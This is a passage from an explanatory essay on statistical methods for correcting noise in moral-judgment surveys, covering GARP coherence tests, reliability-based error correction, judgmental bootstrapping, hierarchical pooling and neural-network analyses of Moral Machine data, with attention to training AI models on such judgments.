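In *Reply to Greene*, Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues (2023) answered that what most needs explaining is why the compromises are so coherent. They argued that responding to incentives isn't enough to produce this coherence, because simulated agents that did only that had a median of 45 violations. They also objected that Greene's account of how people combine emotion and reasoning is too vague to predict how many civilians someone would sacrifice. They concluded that no version of the dual-process theory can explain the results.

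Guzmán and colleagues had used a simulation to test one version of the theory, in which compromises are accidents. They took participants who gave only extreme answers and never violated GARP, and replaced some of those answers with random compromises. In the baseline, 62% of these simulated people had seven or fewer violations, compared with 92% of the real people who compromised. This is good evidence that compromises aren't accidents, but Greene doesn't claim they are. In another version, emotional aversion and concern for total lives each have a steady weight, and people choose the option with the best balance. Their compromises would then satisfy GARP. This version would explain the results, though only by adopting its rival's main idea. Cosmides and colleagues fairly complain that Greene hasn't specified how the weighing works, but they go too far in ruling out every version.

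They also rely on the original study's claim that no inflexible rule can produce coherent compromises. But someone could always pick the middle option on the list or, when two options are in the middle, the one that saves more soldiers. Across the 21 wars, this person would never violate GARP, because their choices match ranking the options by civilians spared multiplied by soldiers saved.

The same example weakens the argument that people couldn't have stayed coherent through conscious reasoning. Guzmán and colleagues point out that a participant would have to keep track of up to 435 relations between outcomes, but a person who follows a simple rule doesn't need to remember any earlier answers. The rule in that example can't account for everyone who compromised. On average, they chose an extreme 42% of the time when a compromise was available, and answers also shifted with the number of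 soldiers saved per civilian. Still, passing the test shows only that some ranking fits a person's answers, not how the person arrived at them.

The study also does not show that the system is specifically moral. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Convention Coverage*, Greene has argued that the brain has no distinctive moral faculty and that moral judgments draw on systems with other uses. Economists already apply the same test to generosity with money, as in *Giving According to GARP* (Andreoni and Miller, 2002). To find out whether people use a special system for moral trade-offs, researchers would need to compare the same people's performance on moral and non-moral tasks.

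### From two goods to many factors

The war study varied the amounts of two moral goods but kept the number of factors fixed, so its participants' coherence is weak evidence about whether people become overloaded when a scenario has eight factors. The study does show that a conflict between two important values isn't enough to make most people incoherent, even when they have to balance those values many times.

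GARP is harder to apply to the factors in a kidney survey. Nearly everyone agrees that saving more soldiers is better if just as many civilians survive, but people disagree about whether a patient's past crimes should count. If two patients differ only in their criminal records, an analyst can't assume which one a respondent ought to prefer.

The test also becomes easier to pass as factors are added, unless researchers design the scenarios carefully. The contradiction between the two wars depended on outcomes that were better than others in one respect and no worse in the other. Suppose researchers describe patients by factors with an agreed direction, drawn independently at random and without ties. With two factors, the chance that one of two patients is ahead on both is 1 in 2. With eight, the chance that one is ahead on everything is 2 × (1/2)⁸, or 1 in 128. Most pairs of patients would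 then not link one answer to another in this way, so a respondent could pass because few pairs could reveal a contradiction.

There seems to be no replication of the war study, and no extension of it that asks people to trade off three or more moral goods. The closest human study may be *Individual Preferences for Giving* (Fisman, Kariv and Markovits, 2007). In one of its experiments, participants divided money among three people, which let the researchers separate participants' generosity towards others from their views about how to divide money between those others. However, the experiment didn't ask participants to judge what is morally right.

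Another approach limits which combinations of answers people can give to a survey, so that getting closer to their view on one question means getting further from their view on another. *Concave Rationalization with an Ideal Point* (2024) does this with two questions. The theory extends to any number of questions, but designing a usable survey with many of them remains an open problem.

Seror (2024), in *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*, applied a similar method to five moral questions at once, but with 39 language models from 2024 as respondents. The questions included whether it is acceptable to withhold the truth to spare someone's feelings, and to restrict people's freedom for the good of society. In each of 160 rounds, a model chose one of 100 combinations of answers. Seven models were more coherent than at least 95% of simulated sets of random choices, when about two would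 be expected to reach that level by chance. This is a much weaker standard than having no violations, and several models chose the first option every time. People might struggle to compare 100 combinations of five answers, so a human version would probably need much shorter lists.

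## How can repeated questions correct average judgments?

Random mistakes do not cancel out when people answer yes-or-no questions, so a survey can give the wrong average however many people take it. Repeating a question shows roughly how often people make such mistakes, and Clayton and colleagues use that estimate to correct the average. They designed the method for political surveys that use pairwise comparisons. Kidney surveys have the same format, but nobody seems to have published a study applying the method to moral judgments.

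### Why random mistakes pull averages towards one half

Suppose 80 out of 100 people think patient A should get the kidney and the other 20 prefer patient B, but everyone has a 10% chance of accidentally choosing the patient they don't prefer. On average, 8 of A's supporters will choose B and 2 of B's supporters will choose A, so A will get 74 votes instead of 80. Mistakes take more votes from A than they add because A has more supporters. They balance only if the true split is 50–50.

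If people rate an act a point too high as often as a point too low, the average rating stays the same. But when people choose between A and B, someone who prefers A can only err by choosing B, so mistakes by A's supporters always reduce the share of people who choose A.

If p is the true share who prefer A and τ is the swapping error, then:

observed share = p(1 − τ) + (1 − p)τ = p(1 − 2τ) + τ

The effect of a factor is the difference between two such shares, for example the share choosing A when A has a dependent and the share when A has none. The τ at the end of the formula cancels out, leaving:

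observed effect = true effect × (1 − 2τ)

With a swapping error of 10%, a dependent that really raises A's share by 20 points will seem to raise it by 16.

### From repeated answers to a corrected average

A person's answers to two identical questions match if both are right or both are wrong. Intra-respondent reliability, r, is therefore:

r = (1 − τ)² + τ² = 1 − 2τ(1 − τ)

To solve for τ, double both sides and subtract 1. The right-hand side becomes 1 − 4τ + 4τ², which is (1 − 2τ)². So:

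1 − 2τ = √(2r − 1), and τ = (1 − √(2r − 1)) ÷ 2

This solution assumes that τ is below one half. The assumption is necessary because someone who always chose the wrong patient would be perfectly reliable. Rearranging the earlier formulas gives the corrections:

corrected share = (observed share − τ) ÷ (1 − 2τ)

corrected effect = observed effect ÷ (1 − 2τ)

If reliability is 75%, then 1 − 2τ = √0.5 = 0.707 and τ = 14.6%. An observed share of 60% becomes (0.60 − 0.146) ÷ 0.707 = 64%, and an observed effect of 10 points becomes 14. The correction grows quickly as reliability approaches 50%:

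| Reliability | Swapping error | Observed share of 60% becomes | Observed effect of 10 points becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5.3% | 61% | 11.2 |
| 81% | 10.6% | 63% | 12.7 |
| 75% | 14.6% | 64% | 14.1 |
| 73% | 16.1% | 65% | 14.7 |
| 60% | 27.6% | 72% | 22.4 |
| 55% | 34.2% | 82% | 31.6 |

The correction increases an effect and its margin of error by the same factor, so the result is no more certain than before. An effect of 10 ± 4 points becomes 14.1 ± 5.7, and the true margin is usually a little wider because τ is also an estimate. Clayton and colleagues suggest several ways to account for this. The simplest is to redraw respondents at random many times, repeat the whole calculation for each draw, and see how much the results vary.

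The only extra data researchers need for the correction comes from one repeated question. *Correct Measurement-Error Bias*, a guide to the projoint software, describes how to automate the rest and says that the correction "reveals true preferences", but this is true only under certain assumptions.

The two answers must be independent, apart from reflecting the same preference. If people remember their first answer and repeat it, measured reliability will be too high and the correction too small. The chance of a mistake must also be unrelated to which option a person prefers. It may vary from person to person, but then the estimate of τ will be too low. In the first section's example, where only half the group wavered, the average error was 14% and reliability was 80%. From that reliability, the formula estimates an error of only 11%, so it would correct an effect of 10 points to 12.9 instead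 of 13.9.

### Comparing groups of respondents

Ignoring random error is riskier when researchers compare groups, because a less reliable group will seem to care less about every factor. In a survey about news articles, Clayton and colleagues found a reliability of about 65% among people aged 18–24 and about 87% among those aged 55 and over. Suppose a moral survey had the same reliabilities, and having a dependent appeared to raise a patient's share by 10 points among younger people and 12 among older people. The corrected effects would be 18 and 14 points, so younger people would actually care more about dependents.

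Such reversals happen in political data, though not often. Clayton and colleagues replicated eight published surveys and made 1,870 comparisons of attributes' effects between groups. The correction widened the difference between the groups in 82% of cases, narrowed it in 12.5% and reversed it in 5%. In Arias and Blair's survey about migrants, Republicans had seemed more opposed than Democrats to admitting house cleaners, but after the correction Democrats were more opposed. In Hainmueller and Hopkins's immigration survey, a 4-point difference between men and women shrank to half a point.

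### What the political surveys show

The researchers recruited 3,289 people for the eight replications and gave each person two of the surveys. Each survey had five questions, followed by a repeat of the first. The new estimates closely matched the published ones, with a median correlation of 0.9 across surveys, even though reliability was only 73–81%. This shows that replication can't detect the bias. If people make mistakes equally often in both versions of a survey, the estimated effects shrink by the same amount, and the results agree.

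People answer ordinary survey questions more reliably than they choose between political candidates. Clayton and colleagues asked 503 people to make such choices and to give their own views on topics such as affirmative action and the role of government. About a week later, 79.5% of the choices between candidates were the same, as were 86.7% to 97.4% of the answers to the three ordinary questions. By the formula above, the swapping error was about 12% for candidates and between 1% and 7% for the ordinary questions.

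This difference does not prove that too much information causes mistakes. People have often thought about which party they support, but they have rarely compared two invented candidates, who may seem about equally good. People would probably also answer more consistently if asked whether past crimes should count against a patient than if asked to choose between two patients. But the simpler question wouldn't show how many years of life a conviction should outweigh.

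Clayton and colleagues also tested the correction on simulated data with swapping errors of 10%, 15% and 20%. It removed nearly all the bias and usually brought estimates closer to the truth overall, except when the true effect was close to zero and the error was large. However, they generated the data with the same swapping process that the correction assumes, so the simulation confirms that the arithmetic works but not that people make mistakes this way.

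### Does the error rate depend on the scenario?

Using one error rate for a whole survey is much easier than estimating one for each question. To see whether this is reasonable, Clayton and colleagues asked 474 people to make 15 choices and then make them again a week later. They varied three things:

- **Inconsistency.** Some candidates held positions typical of their party, and others held positions typical of the opposing party. Reliability was 6 points higher for the most consistent profiles than for the least consistent.
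- **Complexity.** People predicted which of two countries would stand firm in a territorial dispute. The descriptions ranged from a few words, such as "High stakes", to long sentences. Reliability showed no clear trend.
- **Divergence.** People chose between housing developments that were either very similar or very different, such as 10 units against 12 or 12 units against 96. Reliability again showed no clear trend.

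The complexity test varied the wording but kept the number of attributes at six, so it shows little about whether adding factors to a moral scenario would make people less reliable. The divergence result is more surprising, since small differences between options should produce more near ties. But larger differences can strengthen the case for both options. A bigger development might have more homes to rent but be farther away and cost more to build, so people would face the same kind of conflict on a larger scale.

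A follow-up with 599 recruits is more relevant to choices between kidney patients. The researchers removed the party labels and described each candidate by four policy positions. In one version, one candidate was liberal on all four issues and the other was conservative on all four. In the other, each candidate had two liberal positions and two conservative ones. For someone with consistently liberal views, all four factors favor the same candidate in the first version, while two favor each candidate in the second. Average reliability was 80% for the first version and 69% for the second. The swapping error therefore rose from 11% to 19%, which would raise the corrected value of a 10-point effect from 13 points to 16.

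Clayton and colleagues call this design unrealistic because American candidates seldom mix positions this way. That may justify ignoring the result in election surveys, but not in kidney surveys, because a patient with three children can also have a criminal record.

In another test, Clayton and colleagues measured reliability separately for 48 pairs of news articles in two samples. They found little sign that some pairs were consistently less reliable than others. The correlation between the samples was 0.23, which was not statistically significant, compared with 0.85 when they grouped the answers by type of respondent. However, with only about 50 people per pair in one sample and 100 in the other, chance would hide modest differences. If true reliability had a standard deviation of 3 percentage points across pairs, the expected correlation would be about 0.25, so the data are compatible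 with most pairs having a reliability between 69% and 81%. The articles also differed only in source and headline, so the test provides little evidence about choices with many conflicting factors.

### One error rate for easy and hard kidney comparisons

Kidney comparisons vary much more than that. In the study by Keswani and colleagues, people gave their less frequent answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. If those figures are swapping errors, an observed effect of 10 points should be corrected to 11.4 points at the lowest rate and 16.7 at the highest. Keswani and colleagues argue that the instability is not just "random noise" because it increases with difficulty and with how many factors a person seems to use. But people could still be slipping at random, only more often in hard cases, and then a single error rate would be wrong for most comparisons.

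To see what goes wrong, suppose half the questions in a survey are easy, with a swapping error of 1%, and half are hard, with an error of 13%. These figures roughly match the response stability that Boerstler and colleagues found for their easy and hard comparisons. Reliability would be 98.0% on the easy questions and 77.4% on the hard ones. The average is 87.7%, which gives a pooled error of 6.6%. Suppose also that the true share who prefer A is 95% in an easy comparison and 70% in a hard one:

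| | Easy comparison | Hard comparison |
|---|---|---|
| True share preferring A | 95.0% | 70.0% |
| Observed share | 94.1% | 64.8% |
| Corrected with the pooled error | 100.8% | 67.0% |
| Corrected with its own error | 95.0% | 70.0% |

Using the pooled error to correct both comparisons overcorrects the easy one, so the estimated share of people who prefer A exceeds 100%. In the hard comparison, it removes less than half of the bias.

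It can also create a false interaction. Suppose a dependent raises A's share by 20 points in both easy and hard comparisons. The observed effects will be 19.6 points in easy comparisons and 14.8 in hard ones, so dependents will seem to matter less when the choice is hard. The pooled correction changes these to 22.6 and 17.0, which slightly enlarges the false interaction. Correcting easy and hard comparisons separately recovers the true effect of 20 points in both.

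A dependent may also change how hard the comparison is. Suppose that without the dependent the true split is 50–50 and the error rate is 13%, and that with the dependent 80% prefer A and the error rate is 5%. The observed shares preferring A would be 50% and 77%, an effect of 27 points. Correcting this effect with the pooled reliability of the two questions would raise it to 33 points, above the true effect of 30. The researcher should instead correct each share with its own error rate and then subtract.

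To do this, researchers need to repeat questions at each level of difficulty, not just the first question. Clayton and colleagues mention measuring reliability for every pair of profiles, but this takes a great many answers. Researchers could collect fewer answers by grouping comparisons by how their factors conflict, such as one against seven or four against four, and repeating several from each group. If 100 people repeat a hard question, the 95% margin on a swapping error of 13% is about ±5.5 points, and with 400 people it is about ±2.8. Keswani and colleagues already have enough repeated answers to estimate a separate error for each of their six comparisons.

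Grouping comparisons does not solve the whole problem, because a case that is hard for one person can be easy for another. A model fitted to each person's choices can account for this, but fitting one requires further assumptions about how people weigh the factors.

Data from Boerstler and colleagues could directly test the method. In one of their hard comparisons, 71.9% of answers favoured one patient and average response stability was 87.9%. Treating the other 12.1% as the swapping error gives a corrected share of 79%. For patients A and B in the first section, the correction moves A's share only from 52.9% to 54%, because the split was close to even. Participants saw each of these comparisons up to 20 times, so a researcher could calculate the share of people who chose each patient more than half the time. If the correction works for moral judgments, those shares should be close to 79%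 and 54%.

### When one side is more certain than the other

Estimating an error rate for each comparison will not help if people who prefer one option are more certain than people who prefer the other. Suppose patient B has a violent conviction and several children, and 70% of people prefer patient A. They follow a firm rule against giving priority to violent criminals, so they choose B by mistake only 5% of the time. The 30% who prefer B have weighed the conviction against the children and are less sure, so they choose A by mistake 25% of the time.

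If 70% of people favor patient A and vote for A 95% of the time, and the other 30% favor B but vote for A 25% of the time, A will get 0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.25 = 74% of the votes. That is 4 points too high, because B's supporters change sides so often. Reliability will be 82%, and the formula will raise A's share to 80%, increasing the error to 10 points.

Researchers can't detect this problem by showing the comparison twice. Each person will choose A twice, B twice or each patient once, and a single error rate can exactly reproduce the shares of people in those three groups. A third showing would let researchers estimate separate error rates for the two sides, though they would need a large sample.

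### Mistakes that people repeat

The correction treats a repeated answer as evidence that the answer is right. A mistake that someone makes every time therefore raises reliability and lowers the estimated error.

The phone-plan experiment shows how large this problem can be. On the hardest choices, people picked the worse plan about 32% of the time but contradicted themselves only about 26% of the time. That makes their reliability 74%, which implies a swapping error of 15%, less than half the actual error rate. Correcting for a 15% error would raise the share choosing the better plan only from 68% to 76%, although everyone should have preferred that plan.

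### When there may be no preference to recover

The method also assumes that each person prefers one of the two options. Suppose 40% of people firmly favour A, 20% firmly favour B, and 40% think the two patients have equal claims and choose at random. A will get 60% of the votes, and reliability will be 80%. The correction gives A a share of 63%, but the true share is 40% of all people, or 67% of those with a preference. If everyone chose at random, reliability would be about 50% and the correction would divide by a number close to zero. If reliability fell below 50% by chance, the formula would require the square root of a negative number.

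Political scientists have long debated whether people who give unstable answers have real preferences. Stanley Feldman's *Measuring Issue Preferences* (1989) contrasts the view that they do, and that measurement error makes their answers vary, with Philip Converse's theory of "nonattitudes", which holds that many people have no real opinion on the issues in a survey. Feldman argues that asking people the same questions on three occasions doesn't provide enough information to test how well either theory fits. Asking them only twice provides even less information.

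About a quarter of people change their answers when they see the same question twice, and according to Jenke and King (2026), this has been true for at least 75 years. In *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, they draw on 59 surveys and reject the explanations that respondents lack preferences or that researchers' questions are flawed. But even if most people have settled political preferences, they may not have settled views about whether an extra child should outweigh five years on a waiting list.

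Preferences might also change slightly from one moment to the next. In a random utility model, chance affects how good each option seems on a given occasion, and people choose whichever seems better. If so, their answers contain no mistakes, and Clayton and colleagues say researchers should not apply the correction. They think this model is usually wrong for surveys like theirs, because experiments show people systematically violate its requirements, especially when stakes are low and choices are difficult. The Bradley-Terry model used in the kidney studies has the same mathematical form, but its random part could represent either slips or real changes in preference. Researchers therefore have to decide which it represents before they correct anything, and they can't tell from a reliability figure.

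If someone leans 60% towards A and chooses A 60% of the time, Clayton and colleagues treat them as preferring A and count the other 40% of their answers as errors. This makes sense if the aim is to find out which patient most people favour. But if an AI model is supposed to reflect how torn people are, the correction removes information it needs.

### Why the correction cannot repair individual answers

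Even when every assumption holds, the correction changes only the average and can't identify which individual answers are wrong. Suppose 1,000 people answer a question, 600 choose patient A and 400 choose patient B, and reliability is 75%. The corrected share for A is 64%, and about 146 of the recorded answers are wrong. These include about 52 of the 600 answers for A (9%) and 94 of the 400 for B (23%). An answer for B is therefore more likely to be a mistake, but it is still probably correct. Changing all 400 B answers to A would correct about 94 of them and make the other 306 wrong.

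## How can a fitted model of the judge remove noise from individual verdicts?

Repeated questions can correct an average, but they don't show which of a person's answers are wrong. A researcher can at least guess which ones by fitting a model to that person's answers. The researcher estimates how much weight the person gives each factor, uses the weights to predict every choice, and trains the AI model on the predictions instead of the answers.

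In the first section's invented example, the model gave patient A an 86% chance of being chosen when A had two dependents. If the respondent picks B, the researcher treats that as a slip and records A. A more cautious researcher records a soft label, a training label that gives the probability of each verdict, here 86% for A and 14% for B.

The method works because one slip has little effect on weights estimated from dozens of answers. It goes wrong when the model leaves out something the person cares about, because it then treats deliberate answers as slips.

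### Replacing clinicians with their own formulas

Psychologists call this procedure judgmental bootstrapping. (It is unrelated to the statistical bootstrap, which redraws a sample many times.) A classic test, *Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970), reanalysed ratings by 29 clinical psychologists. Each had rated 861 psychiatric patients from least to most psychotic, using only 11 scores from a personality test. Goldberg fitted a weighted sum of the 11 scores to each psychologist's ratings, without using the patients' actual diagnoses, then checked both the ratings and the formulas against those diagnoses.

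The formula was more accurate than the psychologist it imitated in 86% of cases, though the average correlation with the diagnoses rose only from 0.28 to 0.31. On patients not used for fitting, formulas fitted to half the patients still beat 86% of the psychologists, and formulas fitted to a tenth of them were more accurate than the psychologist 72% of the time. In a separate analysis of 200 patients from one setting, formulas based on only 33 ratings, or three per weight, were more accurate 62% of the time. A kidney survey with 60 answers and eight factors has seven or eight answers per weight, but a choice between two patients carries less information than a rating on an 11-step scale.

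Goldberg also derived an equation for when the formula should win:

gain in accuracy = G × R × (1 − S) − C × √(1 − R²) × √(1 − S²)

R is the correlation between the diagnoses and the best additive model of them, and S is the correlation between the judge's ratings and the additive model of the judge. G is the correlation between the predictions of those two models, and C is the correlation between what they leave unexplained. With the average values for the 29 psychologists, the equation gives:

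0.68 × 0.46 × 0.23 − 0.08 × 0.89 × 0.64 = 0.072 − 0.046 = 0.026

The first term is the gain from applying the judge's weights the same way every time. The second is the loss from discarding whatever the judge got right that an additive model can't express, such as an interaction between two test scores. Here the loss cancelled nearly two thirds of the gain.

Later reviews found larger gains on average. *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) pooled 259 judgment tasks from 78 papers. Judges' predictions had an average correlation of 0.55 with the true outcomes, compared with an estimated 0.64 for models of the judges. The models' advantage was larger when judges were inconsistent and outcomes were predictable. It was smaller when judges had expertise or a chance to learn the task, and when they had accurate knowledge that the additive model missed. *The Success of Linear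 Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) excluded studies that gave judges feedback, since people rarely get it in real life. Across 52 tasks, it found an average gain of 0.07. The gain was 0.12 for novices and 0.03 for experts.

### What would count as a better moral verdict?

All these studies checked the judge against some standard, usually a fact such as a diagnosis or a company's bankruptcy. Nobody can look up which of two patients ought to get the kidney, so Kaufmann and Wittmann's results are a reason for caution. The average gain was 0.08 when the standard was objective, but only 0.03 when it was subjective, such as another physician's opinion. The second figure comes from just four tasks, and its 95% confidence interval, −0.19 to 0.25, is compatible with a substantial loss.

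Researchers also disagree about why bootstrapping works. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) says that early advocates, including Dawes himself, thought the model extracts a judge's underlying policy from variable behaviour. But other weighted sums can do just as well. An equally weighted sum of test scores, grades and college selectivity predicted faculty ratings of psychology graduate students with a correlation of 0.48, compared with 0.19 for the admissions committee's own ratings, although the committee's figure rests on only 23 students. *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (Dawes, 1972) had already reported that even linear models with random weights outperformed real judges.

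This is good news for an admissions office, which wants the best students and doesn't much care whose policy is used to select them. But a researcher running a moral survey wants to learn the judge's policy itself. A formula could predict outcomes better than the judge without capturing the judge's values at all, so the success of bootstrapping in clinics is weak evidence that it recovers people's views on who should get a kidney.

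A better standard is the person's own settled view, which researchers can approximate by the answer the person gives most often when shown the same scenario many times. The model improves on the recorded answers if it matches the settled view more often than those answers do. A check of this appears at the end of this section.

### Letting the noise grow with difficulty

In the Bradley-Terry model, the same gap between two patients' scores always produces the same amount of wavering. The phone-plan evidence suggests that this is wrong, because people contradict themselves more when the factors conflict, even if the gap stays the same. Economists handle this by multiplying the gap by a number called the scale:

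P(choose A) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−scale × (score of A − score of B)))

A scale of 1 gives the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. A lower scale means more noise, and a scale of 0 means that the person is tossing a coin. To let noise grow with difficulty, the researcher can write the scale as:

scale = e^(−k × D)

D measures how hard the question is, for example by the amount of conflict, and k is how strongly difficulty affects noise. If k is 0, difficulty has no effect on noise.

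Leaving the scale out can distort the weights as well as the estimated amount of noise. For example, a respondent might value one dependent at exactly ten years of life, with weights of 1.0 per dependent and 0.1 per year. The survey tests years of life with short, clear questions, where the scale is 1, and dependents with long case notes that are easy to misread, where the scale is 0.5.

| Question | True gap | Scale | Chance of choosing the favoured patient | Weight if the scale is ignored |
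|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten extra years, short description | 1.0 | 1.0 | 73% | 0.1 per year |
| One extra dependent, long description | 1.0 | 0.5 | 62% | 0.5 per dependent |

An analyst who assumes a constant scale will conclude that a dependent is worth only five years. Suppose that in a new comparison A has one more dependent and B would gain seven more years. A is ahead by 1.0 − 0.7 = 0.3 under the respondent's own weights, but B is ahead by 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2 under the fitted weights. If the respondent correctly chooses A, the "cleaned" data will record B.

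No statistical technique can fix this survey, because halving the scale would produce exactly the same answers as halving the weight. The designer has to test at least one factor at both levels of difficulty. If ten extra years win 73% of choices in the short format and 62% in the long one, the log-odds have dropped from 1.0 to 0.5, so the scale in the long format is 0.5. Dividing a dependent's apparent weight of 0.5 by this scale gives the correct weight of 1.0. With real data, a computer estimates the weights and the scale, k, together by trying many combinations and keeping the one that makes the recorded answers most probable.

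Once the weights are right, the scale doesn't affect which patient the model picks, because multiplying the gap between the patients' scores by a positive number can't change its sign. The scale still matters for soft labels, which should be closer to 50% on hard questions if the aim is to record how people would answer.

Swait and Adamowicz (1999), in *Choice Environment, Market Complexity and Consumer Behavior*, tested a model of this kind on ten data sets. Four recorded real choices, such as yogurt purchases and how people in São Paulo travelled to work, and six came from surveys on subjects including orange juice, apartments and places to hunt moose. They measured complexity by entropy, which is highest when all the options are equally likely to be chosen, and let the scale follow a curve:

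scale = e^(a × entropy + b × entropy²)

The squared term allows noise to rise and then fall. The entropy for each set of options was calculated from the same weights that the model was estimating.

Swait and Adamowicz could reject the assumption of a constant scale in eight of the ten data sets. As complexity increased, noise rose and then fell in four of the eight, and fell throughout in the other four. The orange juice survey shows the first pattern. With the published estimates (a = −3.225 and b = 2.963), the scale drops from 1 at zero entropy to 0.42 at an entropy of 0.54, then climbs to about 1.8 at an entropy of 1.25. They suggest that people may put more effort into harder choices, or that noise falls at the top end because the options have become nearly the same. They also note that some data sets contained few easy choices, which could hide a rise in noise.

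A researcher who assumes that noise grows with difficulty might therefore make the weights worse. It is safer to estimate the relationship from the data and allow it to be nonlinear. Swait and Adamowicz assumed that everyone in a data set had the same tastes, so some of what looks like changing noise could be disagreement between people. They also studied consumers, and it is unknown whether moral judgments follow either pattern.

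Entropy wouldn't capture conflict in a kidney survey, because with only two options it depends entirely on the gap between them, so the researcher would need a separate measure of conflict. Measuring difficulty can also help when planning the survey. Danthurebandara and colleagues found in simulations that designers get better estimates when they allow for changing noise while choosing the questions, rather than only when analysing the answers.

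### Borrowing from other people's answers

Goldberg also averaged all 29 psychologists' ratings for each patient. The averages had a correlation of 0.35 with the diagnoses, compared with 0.31 for the typical formula. Fitting a formula to the averages brought no further improvement because averaging had already removed most of the noise.

In a moral survey, averaging everyone's answers would also remove their disagreements. Partial pooling is a compromise. A hierarchical model estimates everyone's weights together, on the assumption that people are scattered around a group average, and moves each person's weights part of the way towards it. Karelaia and Hogarth recommend models of this kind for future studies of judgment. In the simplest version:

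pooled weight = B × (person's own estimate) + (1 − B) × (group average)

B = (variance between people) ÷ (variance between people + squared standard error of the person's estimate)

If a person has answered many questions, the standard error is small and B is close to 1, so the model gives most of the weight to that person's answers. If they have answered only a few, it gives more weight to everyone else's.

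Suppose the average weight on a dependent is 1.0, with a standard deviation of 0.5 between people. One respondent's own answers suggest a weight of 2.0, and another's suggest −0.4, perhaps because the second respondent thinks the system already neglects people without families.

| Answers | Standard error | B | Own estimate of 2.0 becomes | Own estimate of −0.4 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1.00 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
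| 60 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| 240 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 1.8 | −0.1 |

With 60 answers, pooling moves the second respondent's estimated weight on dependents from −0.4 to slightly above zero, which implies a slight preference for patients with dependents. This is an improvement if the −0.4 was due to noise. But if the respondent really does favour patients without dependents, the model has replaced their view with a weaker version of the majority's, and every cleaned verdict that is decided by whether a patient has dependents will be wrong.

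Pooling still reduces the expected error for most people. In this example, it halves the average squared error of the weights when each person has given 60 answers. But if true weights follow a bell curve, it increases the expected error for anyone more than about 1.7 standard deviations from the average, or roughly one person in twelve. These people have the most unusual views, and preserving those views is especially important in a survey meant to represent a whole population.

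The damage can be worse when a minority holds a distinct position, for instance that dependents should never count. A bell curve can't represent a cluster of people at exactly zero, so the model treats them as badly measured members of the majority. Researchers can instead let the model divide people into several groups, each with its own average, or ask more questions of respondents who seem unusual. They should also check predictions separately for those respondents, because average accuracy can be high even when the model gets a few people badly wrong.

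### Using a neural network to find missing interactions

If an additive model is missing an interaction, the obvious way to find it is to look at the questions where the model's predictions are furthest from people's answers. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, argue that this works badly with large data sets. The expected squared difference between a model's prediction and the data is:

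(model's true error)² + noise variance

When there are millions of different questions, the largest differences between a simple model's predictions and the raw answers mostly occur where the noise happened to be extreme. Agrawal and colleagues instead train a flexible neural network on the same answers and compare the simple model with the network's predictions. The network learns from many similar questions at once, so its predictions are less noisy than the raw answers to any one of them. This helps only if the network's own errors are smaller than the noise it removes. Nobody can measure that directly, so the researchers waited until they had enough data for the network to predict better than the simple model.

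The analysis used 15.2 million decisions from the Moral Machine, a website that asks visitors whom a driverless car should kill when it can't avoid killing someone. Each decision was between two groups of pedestrians, drawn from 20 types of character such as girls, doctors, criminals and dogs. The dilemmas also varied in which group was in the car's path and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally.

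The "utilitarian" model gave each type of character a value and added up the values on each side. The "deontological" model ignored who the characters were and penalised a side if saving it meant swerving or if its pedestrians were crossing illegally. The hybrid model combined the two and had 22 weights, while the network had more than 3,000. The researchers fitted every model to about 80% of the dilemmas and tested it on the rest, so that no model could score well by memorising answers.

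| Model | Correct predictions on new dilemmas |
|---|---|
| Deontological | 63.0% |
| Utilitarian | 71.9% |
| Hybrid | 75.6% |
| Hybrid after four rounds of additions | 76.8% |
| Neural network | 76.8% |

The largest difference between the hybrid model and the raw data came from a dilemma in which a car was heading for four people, with a dog and three cats on the other side. In the data, 99.4% of 649 decisions killed the people. In 44 similar dilemmas, the figure was between 11% and 26%, and the network predicted 17%. Agrawal and colleagues attributed the 99.4% to noise and ignored it. They were probably right to ignore it, but random slips can't explain it. If each of 649 independent visitors had a 17% chance of killing the people, the result would almost never be more than about 5 points from 17%. Something else must have gone wrong, perhaps a recording error or one visitor answering repeatedly.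 A network can smooth over corrupted data like this, which a model of random slips does not account for.

Comparing the hybrid model with the network was more useful. In one case, a person was crossing illegally in the car's path and an animal was crossing legally on the other side. The hybrid model predicted that 70% of participants would choose to kill the person, while the network predicted 27% and the actual figure was 30%. The hybrid model had added the penalty for swerving to the penalty for illegal crossing, and together they outweighed the extra value of a human. Most participants seem to have followed a simpler rule, that people come before animals whatever the other circumstances. The researchers added this rule and others like it, refitted the hybrid model and repeated the comparison until it predicted as well as the network.

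No model that ignores who is answering could get close to 100%, because visitors disagree. A table that always gives the majority's answer to each dilemma scores 80.4%, and even that figure is inflated because the researchers built and tested the table on the same answers. By raising the hybrid model's score from 75.6% to 76.8%, the additions therefore closed at least a quarter of the gap to the best possible score.

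Searching through data this way can produce false patterns, so the researchers ran three preregistered experiments on about 2,000 new participants. One tested an interaction between age and responsibility. Participants chose between a child and an old person, or between the same two with an adult added to each side. In an additive model the two adults cancel out, so the choice should stay the same. The choice mostly stayed the same when the child was crossing legally. When the child was crossing illegally, participants were less willing to save the child's side if it also included an adult. This result was significant in three of the four versions. People may excuse a child who breaks the law but not an adult, which would explain the result. Correcting the data with an additive model would have removed this effect as error.

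When the choice was between a person and a dog, participants also saved criminals less often than other people. In the third experiment, they gave pedestrians the benefit of the doubt about crossing legally only when the car was heading for the pedestrian they valued more. This last pattern is harder to defend, and Agrawal and colleagues suggest it may be motivated reasoning. An interaction that appears across participants can be a bias they share, so finding one doesn't settle whether an AI model should learn it.

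Goel, Das and Chopra (2026), in *Building Interpretable Models for Moral Decision-Making*, trained a small transformer, the kind of network used in chatbots, with about 104,000 parameters on about 3.7 million Moral Machine decisions. It correctly predicted 77.1% of another 1.7 million decisions, on scenarios it had not seen. These decisions came from a different subset than the one used in 2019, limited to visitors who had also filled in the site's survey, so the result isn't evidence of progress since then. The study also didn't compare the transformer with an additive model, so the 77.1% doesn't show how much the transformer gains from interactions.

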